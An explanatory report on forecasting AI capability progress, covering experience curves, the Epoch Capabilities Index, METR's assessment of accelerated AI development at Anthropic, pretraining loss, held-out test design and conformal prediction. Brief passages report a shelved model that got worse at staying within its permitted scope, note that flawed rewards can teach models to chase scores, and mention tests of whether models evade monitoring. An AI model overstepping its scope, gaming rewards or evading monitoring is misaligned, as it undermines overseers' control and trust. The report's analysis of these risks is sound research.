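Knowing a technology's inputs improves forecasts surprisingly little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) studied 51 of the same technologies using the experience curve, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. The forecasts used actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess, but were only slightly better than forecasts based on time alone.

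Total production usually grows so steadily that it contains almost the same information as the date. Computing power may likewise add little to the date in AI forecasts. When Pimpale and colleagues compared forecasts based on computing power with forecasts based on release dates, computing power gave smaller errors in only one of the three ways of predicting a benchmark score.

A planned surge in inputs makes the forecast less certain, even if outsiders know the plan exactly. In Lafond and colleagues' formula, the part of the variance due to the unknown trend depends on how much the input will grow compared with its past growth. With five years of steady history and a five-year horizon, the total variance is 10σ² if the input keeps growing at the old rate and 25σ² if it grows twice as fast, because the forecaster is extrapolating further beyond the data.

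Forecast errors can share a direction, as they did for energy costs. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made forecasts for six energy technologies from various past years and checked them against costs in 2019. Ranges from statistical models contained the observed cost more often than experts' ranges did, but every method underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Farmer and Lafond had found a slight tendency to overestimate progress at long horizons, so forecasters cannot simply shift every interval toward faster progress.

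The newest test covers technology adoption, which usually follows an S-shaped curve. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, assembled data on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead and when adoption had reached only 5% of its final level.

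*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes an account of the same project, reports that forecasts of real technologies were less accurate than the model implied. Wagenvoort therefore widened the intervals by an amount fitted to errors in the hindcasts. Leaving out any one technology barely changed this amount. Intervals for artificial data that followed the model exactly needed almost no widening, so the extra width reflects a mismatch between the model and real technologies.

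The size of such a correction is uncertain. For the electricity that solar panels will supply in 2050, the thesis gives a 90% interval of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, while the later paper by Wagenvoort and colleagues gives 18 to 290. The central estimates are nearly the same, about 80 and 85, but the upper end is 36 times the lower end in the thesis and 16 times in the paper.

The thesis also finds that standard fits of S-shaped curves tend to underestimate the final level, and that this bias can persist even when 30% of the curve is visible. A forecaster who fits such a curve to early AI scores could therefore predict a plateau well below the real one.

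### Are past errors in AI forecasts representative?

The technology hindcasts show that forecast intervals for engineered progress can match the actual errors if past errors are representative of future ones. They do not show that AI meets this condition, and several differences between AI and the technologies in the hindcasts make it doubtful.

Costs are easier to track over time than abilities. A kilowatt-hour was the same product in 2010 as in 1960, and Farmer and Lafond say that finding such constant units is a ubiquitous problem in technology forecasting. AI benchmarks become too easy after a few years, and METR's estimate of the doubling time changed by a fifth when METR updated its tasks. The record of forecast errors for any one AI measure is therefore short, and some of the error comes from changes in the measure.

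Adding benchmarks helps less than adding technologies. Farmer and Lafond could combine errors from separate industries, and they removed technologies that were too similar. AI benchmark scores mostly come from the same few developers, and BenchPress could predict them from two numbers per model. Errors on a hundred benchmarks may therefore provide little more evidence about the next change of recipe than errors on a few.

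Using AI to speed up AI research has a partial precedent in computing, where engineers use computers to design better chips. Transistors, memory and hard drives are among the 53 technologies, and their forecast errors fit the common pattern well enough for the pooled test to succeed. However, Farmer and Lafond cite studies finding that computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and they suggest that a constant rate of improvement may be a good approximation only for 50 years or less. If AI speeds up its own development much more than computers did, that approximation could break down far sooner.

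The technology data also cover only the costs of products that companies sold, whereas an unreleased AI model is closer to a prototype. Even perfect forecasts for released products would not show whether a company's prototypes follow the same trend, or whether the company holds back the unusual ones.

The AI forecasts most similar to these hindcasts are the leaderboard score ceilings and the forecasts for programming agents, and their results have been mixed. They failed most clearly on MATH Level 5 and for simple agents, in both cases after improvements in training methods that were rare or absent in the earlier data.

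Past forecast errors are therefore a reasonable guide when forecasting a few months ahead, on a benchmark with a stable record, for a model that continues a familiar recipe. For a redesigned model, they are useful only if they include errors from forecasts of earlier redesigns that were made without knowledge of the new recipes. INET Oxford, where Farmer and Lafond work, is planning a research programme on technological change that will cover how AI capabilities improve. The programme could greatly enlarge the record for released models, but errors for unreleased models will remain unknown unless developers disclose those models' scores.

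## What did the unreleased models disclosed in 2026 show about the forecasts?

Outsiders can check a forecast for an unreleased model only if its developer discloses the model's results. Developers did so several times in 2026. In April, Anthropic disclosed results for Claude Mythos Preview without making the model generally available. It later showed METR the scores of newer internal models, and in November and December OpenAI and Anthropic published the losses their models reach in pretraining. Much of this evidence is reported on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale, or on Anthropic's private version of it.

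### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Epoch AI calculates ECI scores for 264 models from 59 benchmarks. It first rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as 0. If some questions are known to be faulty, the highest achievable score counts as 1. The main part of the first FrontierMath benchmark had an error rate of 43%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 0.40/0.57, or 70%. Epoch AI keeps the highest result when a model has results from several settings, and drops models with fewer than four scores.

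The index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model gets one number for its capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *k*, which is high if a small difference in capability changes the score a lot. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*k*(*C* − *D*))).

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 169 should score 71%, and one with a capability of 174 should score 80%. Because many models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch AI can find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together.

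An interval around one model's ECI score is a confidence interval for an already-tested model. It describes how precisely benchmarks measure that model's capability, and the measurement becomes less precise as benchmark scores approach 100%. In the example, a 2-point error in the benchmark score shifts the estimated capability by 0.8 index points for a model that scores 50% and by about 4 for one that scores 95%.

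Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most Claude models do better at programming and worse at mathematics than expected from their general ECI. An interval that is right for a Claude model's ECI could therefore be centred too low for a programming benchmark.

### The record scores of late 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to its November 11 newsletter, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then beat that trend with a score of 174. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 5-point gain is about four months of progress at the old rate.

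GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the current scale. If GPT-5 was on the trend line, the line had reached about 168 by November 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored about 6 points above it. GPT-6 Astra came out earlier and scored 169, which was above even the line's November value.

A model can score above a trend line and still fall inside a prediction interval. If record scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of at least 4 points, a 90% interval would have included a score of 174, even for a forecaster who knew the line exactly. The comparison with the trend is evidence of faster progress, but it does not show whether a calibrated interval would have excluded that score.

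### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic covered models that the public could not test. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data they received included benchmark scores for internal models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and forecasts of a future model's results, according to a list quoted by the newsletter thezvi.

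Three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also identified a 2022 model that Anthropic never released.

METR measured progress on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The AECI uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. hugobowne explains in *Epoch AI* that the two indexes are not directly comparable because the public and internal data overlap only sparsely. Fable 5.2's ECI score of 174 therefore cannot be placed on the AECI trend.

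The table gives METR's estimates of how fast AECI scores have grown since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figure, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| With the newest unreleased models added | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
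| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (perhaps 1.3 or 3) |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, the unreleased models caused the rise from 1.7 to 1.9. That change is small compared with the width of the confidence interval, and including other developers' models makes a larger difference. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

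The lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, is outside the 95% interval. The interval covers chance variation within one analysis but not the choice between analyses, which was also the main omission from the published ranges for time horizons. METR also gave a wider range, writing that it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. It gave no probability for that range, so nobody could check its calibration even if the true rate became known.

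METR also thinks the index may overstate real improvement because its tasks are easy to verify. It thinks growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, too. Members of METR's team disagreed with each other, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Outsiders cannot examine most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

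Some forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team did not expect a substantial one, according to thezvi. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so knowing how much compute Anthropic used would not have helped much. A forecaster who applied the old relation between compute and capability would also have predicted too little. METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

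### Would an interval have contained the internal models?

METR's ranges describe a rate of progress, and a prediction interval for a single model has to be wider. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted a line to the AECI scores of eight of its frontier models, the last of which was Claude Opus 4.6, and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. If that was the earlier rate, a rate 1.9 times as fast would be 26 points a year, with a 95% range of 20 to 38.

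The expected gain over three months is then 6.5 points, with a range of 5.1 to 9.5 from uncertainty in the growth rate alone. If individual models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% prediction interval for a model finished three months from now is 0.4 to 13.1 points above the line's present level. This interval is nearly three times as wide as the first range.

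Anthropic's line also provides a rough test of the forecasts. The released model Claude Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Anthropic has not published scores for Models 2 to 4, but METR's estimate implies that a typical internal model in October 2026 was about 12 points above where a year of progress at the old rate would have put it.

A 90% prediction interval would have contained these results only if the earlier models' results were scattered widely enough around the fitted line. The table gives the minimum scatter needed, assuming the forecaster fitted a line to eight evenly spaced models. The fit for the second row ends in October 2025.

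| Unreleased model | Distance above the old trend (points) | Smallest scatter for the interval to contain it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| Typical internal model, October 2026 | about 12 | 3.9 |

If the line explained 96% of the variance in scores, as METR's long-run trend did for time horizons, the scatter around it would be about 2 points. Mythos Preview would then have been just outside the interval, and the October model far outside.

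A forecaster who kept refitting the line during 2026 would have done better. After one year, a line with 1.9 times the old slope is only 2.7 points above one with 1.7 times the old slope. The newest internal models must have been more than 2.7 points above the lower line, because new results move a fitted line only part of the way towards them. But a 90% interval with a scatter of 2 points extends more than 3 points either way, so it could well have contained them.

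The internal models matter more for what they imply about later forecasts. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. In that case, a forecast from the old line would stay about 6 points too low, whereas with a steeper slope the error would keep growing by about 12 points a year. The unreleased models' scores fit the steeper slope better, although outsiders have to rely largely on METR for this, and released models are a selected sample.

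### What the pretraining losses showed

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's models predict its internal code. The measure is loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between for each token. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), GPT-4 about 0.91 (2.5), and a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics about 0.76 (2.1).

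In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's published curve then drops steeply to GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model is lower still. METR calculates in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. A forecaster who extended the earlier rate would have predicted only about a seventh of the drop since early 2026.

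A forecast based on a standard scaling law would have had the same kind of error, because such a law predicts smaller and smaller drops when compute grows at a steady rate. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation.

The drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is a larger advance if the floor of the loss is higher, and OpenAI doesn't know the floor. If the floor is 0.3, the drop removes a quarter of the reducible loss, which would take about 7 times the compute if reducible loss fell with compute as it did for Chinchilla. If the floor is 0.6, the drop removes almost half, which would take about 80 times the compute on the same assumption. These compute figures are only illustrative because the Chinchilla exponents come from different data.

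Part of the curve's shape could come from how OpenAI measured it. The company changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.91 per token becomes 0.96, even though the model predicts the code equally well. Without a correction, the change would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is a measurement artefact, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out.

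### Kaplan's objections

Pachocki proposed that developers agree to limits on loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

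The main one is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 AECI points, which is about 1.6 years of progress at Anthropic's old rate. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140.

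Even a forecaster who knew an internal model's exact loss would therefore need a wide interval for its capability, unless the developer also disclosed how it trained the model after pretraining. OpenAI acknowledges that its measure misses advances outside pretraining. Pachocki expects new capabilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

Kaplan also warns that developers could game a limit on loss, and that such a limit could push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores rather than the intended goal. Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including an index such as the ECI and direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring.

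According to the same article, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far less. This is useful to anyone who forecasts from compute.

### Slower growth on real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks have greatly overestimated what AI can do in practice. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published on the tasks their own staff give to AI. The AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 16-minute figure is higher than OpenAI's own because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools the AI uses.

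For comparison, Naam converts ECI scores into time horizons. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five ECI points. The horizons estimated this way are about 9 hours at OpenAI, 33 times as long as the real one, and about 6 hours at Google, 41 times as long. By the same rule, these gaps equal 25 to 27 ECI points, or almost two years of progress at 14 points a year.

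Some of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. Its human times are for people with general skills, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for a factor of ten would still leave gaps of about 3 and 4 times. The conversion is also uncertain for the newest models, because METR's tasks are too short to measure their horizons reliably. The two scales are not independent, because METR's time horizons are among the 59 benchmarks in the ECI.

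Naam finds that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, implied. This is the more important objection for forecasters, because a gap of constant size would not change the growth rate. However, it rests on a few months of data from one company, which also changed its method between its September and November publications. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, so if they give better models harder or vaguer work, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than ability does.

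Different measures can make the same forecast look too cautious or too bold. thezvi thinks Anthropic's twofold speed-up is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, while Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right, since METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. An interval calibrated on such tasks may not be calibrated for the messier work inside a company.

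### Scales with no natural unit

Another dispute is whether the speed of AI progress can be measured at all. Nobody has shown that a ten-point gain in ECI represents the same improvement at 120 as at 160. Benchmark scores can rank models, but the distances between models depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from its difficulty and slope. If each AECI point gained since October 2025 represented half as much improvement as an earlier one, METR's 1.9-fold speed-up would disappear.

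The choice of scale also changes how the same progress looks. If the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points, a steady gain of 14 points a year makes the horizon about seven times as long each year. This progress appears as a straight line on a chart of ECI scores but as exponential growth on a chart of time horizons.

Several measures support part of this criticism. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared different trends on four metrics. For three of them combined, two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning-model line started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves also fitted individual metrics well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth metric, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

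The lack of a natural unit does not affect the coverage of interval forecasts, as long as any change of scale keeps models in the same order. If a forecaster converts both ends of an interval and the eventual result to such a scale, a result that was inside the interval stays inside.

The choice of scale matters when a forecaster extends a trend. Suppose the best models in three successive years score 122, 136 and 150. A straight line predicts 164 a year later and 178 a year after that. Another forecaster converts each score *C* to *e*^(*C*/50), fits a straight line and converts back. That line matches the three past scores to within 1.3 points, but it predicts 159 and 168. Three scores are too few to tell on which scale progress is steady, so an interval for the second year should allow for the 10-point difference.

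## What would make a held-out test convincing, and can bad intervals be corrected?

Developers seldom publish scores for unreleased models, so most evidence about interval forecasts comes from tests in which researchers hide the scores of public models and then forecast them. The models they choose determine which real forecast the test resembles.

### Four ways to hide models

| Models to hide | Real forecast it imitates | What can leak into the test |
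|---|---|---|
| A random selection | A missing score in a well-studied family | Siblings and fine-tuned copies of the hidden model |
| Whole families | The first model from a new developer | Distilled or merged relatives in other families |
| The largest | A bigger model forecast from smaller ones | Recent training methods, through small new models |
| The newest | The next release | Choices of method made with hindsight, and new versions of old base models |

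Hiding models at random gives the easiest test to pass. Suppose a hidden model scores 62 and someone else's fine-tuned copy of it, still in the fitting data, scores 61. A forecaster can get very close by predicting 61, but nobody outside the developer has a copy of an unreleased model. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, used a leaderboard on which one family has almost 60 models. If a researcher hid a tenth of the leaderboard at random, dozens of models from that family would usually remain. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* acknowledges that predicting a stronger model from weaker ones alone is a different problem from filling gaps in a table, and that a scaling law suits it better.

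Biologists have measured how much this kind of leakage helps. Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the developers of ProGen3, an AI model of proteins, filtered near-copies out of the training data either loosely or strictly. Compared with strict filtering, loose filtering lowered the loss by 0.076 on test proteins that were 30% similar to the training data and by 0.329 on those that were 90% similar.

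Holding out whole model families keeps a test model's close relatives out of the training data. *ModelLens* (2026), a system that recommends models for a given task, lost less than 5 percentage points on three measures of ranking quality when its developers removed all modern families from its training data. The loss varied between families, however, and a system can rank models well without predicting their scores accurately. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It used 14 models from OpenAI, Meta and Google to choose a fixed set of test questions, then used those questions to rank three models from other families. The ranking was perfect in five of nine comparisons and roughly reversed in two, and nothing in the results indicated that those two had failed.

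A family split can also be stricter than the real task. Someone forecasting a new GPT model can use the scores of earlier GPT models, so an interval based on errors from a test that excludes the whole family would probably be too wide.

Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, split models by size, fitting curves to 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama 2 7B and testing them on 30 larger ones. They filled in missing scores using only the 47, so the fit used no information about the larger models. On arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the cutoff to a quarter of its usual level, because at the usual level many of the smaller models already had nearly perfect scores, which made the test trivial. For two benchmarks of AI agents, they held out the best tenth of models instead. One of those test sets included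 GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the frontier model in the other was GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail.

A split by size can put a small model from 2026 in the fitting set and a large one from 2024 in the test set, which gives the forecaster information about later training methods. A split by date avoids this, but a model released after the cutoff may still be a new version of an old base model. Zhang and colleagues therefore plotted later models from base families already on the leaderboard separately from those in new families.

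To imitate a frontier forecast as closely as possible, a researcher fits the method to models released before a certain date and tests it on later models that used more computing power than any in the fit. The researcher must also choose the method, the benchmarks and the rule for selecting test models without looking at the later scores. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) review 119 papers on estimating benchmark results from partial tests and also recommend testing on newly released models, because stronger models may answer differently from those used to build the method. The drawback is that very few models meet all these conditions.

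### Why twenty models can count as three

The models that remain are usually related, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose *n* forecast errors each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. Their average has variance

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The average of *m* independent errors has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models,

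*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With 20 models and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the effective number of models is 20/6.7, or about 3. Adding models barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3. Arcadia Science gives an extreme example from biology, in which 200 species consist of two groups of 100 identical species, so the effective sample size is two.

The figure of 3 applies to testing whether forecasts are too high or too low on average. Correlated errors affect estimates of coverage less, because coverage depends only on whether each error puts the result outside the interval. If errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between hits on 90% intervals is only about 0.06, so 20 models count as about 10 independent ones. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, as they might for fine-tuned copies of one model, 20 models count as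 about 2.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates how many parameters a model has from how many obscure facts it knows, found similar errors in related models. The researchers held out each of 93 open models in turn and found that a 90% interval had to extend a factor of 3.2 above and below the estimate. The estimates for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B were about 3.5 to 4.2 times their true size, and the estimate for Nemotron 70B, which NVIDIA built from Llama 3.1 70B, was 7 times its true size. The estimates for several small Qwen models were only 0.3 to 0.4 times their true size. A simple count would include the three 70B models as three separate misses, although they may all have the same cause.

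A better test reports coverage by model family as well as by model. It can also estimate the uncertainty in coverage by resampling whole families, as METR does with its task families, but this is unreliable with fewer than about ten families.

### Released and unreleased models

Even a perfect test on released models would not establish that the intervals are calibrated for unreleased ones, because developers choose which models to release. Forecasts based on released models will tend to be too high for models withheld because they are weak or unfinished, and too low for models withheld because the developer considers them too capable to release safely. If withheld models score one standard deviation above the forecast on average, a 90% interval calibrated on released models will contain 74% of them. If they score two standard deviations above it, the interval will contain 36%.

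The direction is harder to predict when the reason is safety. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, via CNA), GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model follows human intent. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal (republished by Mint) that keeping a model within its permitted scope trades off against stopping it from giving up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at persisting but worse at staying within scope.

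A model that rarely gives up will probably do well on benchmarks with long tasks, and may also be more likely to fail a safety review. If so, rejecting models for overstepping their scope removes some of the best performers from the public record, even though the developer doesn't choose which models to release by their benchmark scores. Forecasts based on released models would then be too low for models shelved for this reason.

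A shelved model can also belong to more than one group. OpenAI is still refining the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, so it was unfinished as well as unsafe. Mint reports that many of the known security incidents with AI agents involved other OpenAI models, which the company never planned to release. Jain says in The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* that the bar is "extremely high" for models OpenAI ships to users. OpenAI may therefore use models internally that don't resemble its released ones.

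In principle, a forecaster can correct for selection by reweighting the calibration errors. If withheld models are more often large than released ones, the errors on large released models should count for more. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, explains that the forecaster must know how the mix of models differs between released and withheld models, and that models with the same known features must have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Outsiders don't know the mix. The second condition fails if the developer decides what to release after seeing the scores, because two models of the same size and family can then have different chances of release.

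An election experiment in the same paper shows how much selective disclosure can matter. Barber and colleagues predicted the change in Democratic votes between 2016 and 2020 in 1,957 US counties, using only the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone, as if those had reported first. Ordinary conformal intervals meant to contain 90% of the results contained 74.3%.

### Giving recent errors more weight

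If forecasts have become less accurate over time, a forecaster can give old errors less weight. Barber and colleagues suggest counting each error ρ times as much as the next newer one, where ρ is now a chosen number slightly below 1 and not a correlation. The new model's error is unknown, so it is treated as infinite and given a weight of 1. The half-width of a 90% interval is then the smallest value for which errors of that size or less carry at least 90% of the total weight.

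They prove a limit on the damage from old data:

loss of coverage ≤ the sum over calibration models of (share of total weight) × (distance).

The distance measures how much the joint distribution of the errors would change if that calibration model and the new one swapped places. It ranges from 0 (no change) to 1. For exchangeable data it is 0, so the weights don't harm coverage. The forecaster must choose the weights before seeing the errors.

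Suppose there are 19 calibration models, and the developers changed their recipe just before the last five. In the worst case, the 14 older errors are irrelevant to the new model. With equal weights, they make up 14/20 of the total weight, so coverage could fall from 90% to 20%. With ρ = 0.95, they make up 59%, and the guaranteed coverage rises to 31%. The real coverage would probably be much higher in both cases, but the guarantee is too weak to rely on.

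The weights also widen the interval. The half-width was the 18th smallest of the 19 errors with equal weights, but it is always the largest with ρ = 0.95. With ρ = 0.9 or lower, a 90% interval is infinitely wide however many models the forecaster has, because the new model always gets more than 10% of the weight. When the older record is long, keeping the worst-case loss below 5 points with ρ = 0.95 takes 58 models released since the change, and the recipe may change again before there are that many.

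The method works better with plenty of data. In one simulation by Barber and colleagues, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly after the 500th and 1,500th of 2,000 cases. The table gives the results for 90% intervals.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 83.5% | 5.99 |
| Recent errors weighted more | 88.4% | 6.83 |
| Recent cases also weighted more in fitting the formula | 90.6% | 4.13 |

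The last row is the most useful for AI forecasts because refitting the formula to recent cases makes the errors smaller, while widening the interval only compensates for an outdated formula. But the simulation had at least 500 cases after each change, and an AI forecaster may have only three.

### Widening after a miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval according to its recent record. The forecaster starts with a miss rate α of 10% and updates it after each result:

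new α = old α + γ × (0.10 − miss).

Here miss is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and the step size γ sets how strongly the method reacts. A lower α gives a wider interval.

In the following example, γ is 0.05 and past errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points. From the fourth model on, a new recipe adds about 20 points to every score, and the forecaster does not refit the formula.

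| Model | α | Interval (points either way) | Actual error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 13.2 | 5 | Inside |
| 2 | 0.105 | 13.0 | 8 | Inside |
| 3 | 0.110 | 12.8 | 3 | Inside |
| 4 (new recipe) | 0.115 | 12.6 | 22 | Miss |
| 5 | 0.070 | 14.5 | 19 | Miss |
| 6 | 0.025 | 17.9 | 21 | Miss |
| 7 | −0.020 | Unlimited | 20 | Inside |

The interval is narrowest when the new recipe arrives, because the three preceding successes narrowed it. It widens only after the first miss, and not by enough to cover the next two models. After three misses, α is negative and the interval covers every possible score. It stays that wide for five models, until successes raise α above zero.

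With a larger γ, the intervals would adjust faster but their widths would be less stable. Gibbs and Candès used a γ of 0.005 to forecast the daily volatility of share prices. With that value, the first miss at an α of 0.10 would widen the interval in the example from ±13.2 points to only ±13.3. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes performance as highly sensitive to the choice of γ and lists several later methods that tune it automatically. None of these methods can respond to a change before it shows up in the data.

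Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run miss rate approaches the target however the data change. After *T* forecasts, for a 90% target and a starting α of 0.10, the difference is at most

(0.9 + γ)/(*T*γ).

With γ = 0.05, the bound is 63 percentage points after 30 forecasts, which guarantees almost nothing. It takes 380 forecasts to reduce the bound to 5 points. Their share-price forecasts had a new result every trading day and used the previous 1,250 days for calibration, a record that no series of frontier models can match.

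The method also needs the true value after every forecast. If a developer never discloses an internal model's score, the forecaster can't use it to update the intervals. A forecaster who updates only on released models will at best get the right coverage for released models, and the selection gap will remain.

### Several curves and occasional jumps

Forecasters can prepare for some surprises by including several curve shapes in the forecast, since the best shape varies between datasets. Bryant and Liu's formula, for example, had the lowest error in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests but did much worse than its best rival in one of the other two.

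A forecaster with more than one plausible curve should combine their probability distributions rather than average their intervals. Suppose two equally likely curves predict scores of 70 and 82, and models' scores scatter around the correct curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. The separate 90% intervals are 63.4 to 76.6 and 75.4 to 88.6. Averaging their ends gives 69.4 to 82.6, which is no wider than either interval and would contain only 56% of results. To combine the distributions, the forecaster repeatedly picks a curve at random and draws a score around it. The middle 90% of these draws runs from 64.9 to 87.1.

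The forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each curve, which is mostly a matter of judgement when the curves fit the past equally well, as four of them did for METR's time horizons. Averaging also accounts only for disagreement between the listed curves. Bryant and Liu say a fit applies to one kind of architecture, training data and recipe, so a new recipe can make all the listed curves wrong in the same direction.

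Forecasts need a separate term for jumps. Suppose ordinary scatter has a standard deviation of 3 points and a new recipe would add 15. The upper end of a 90% interval is 4.9 points above the no-jump forecast if there is no chance of a jump, 5.6 points above it if the chance is 2%, and 15 points above it if the chance is 10%. The increase is sudden because the interval leaves out the top 5% of outcomes, which includes almost all jumps only when their probability is well below 5%.

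A short record cannot show which of these probabilities is right, because even fairly common jumps may be missing from it. A forecaster can use jump rates from other developers or benchmarks, but must assume they apply. Where that assumption is doubtful, a forecast is more informative if it gives separate intervals for a model with a familiar recipe and a redesigned model, along with the probability of a redesign.

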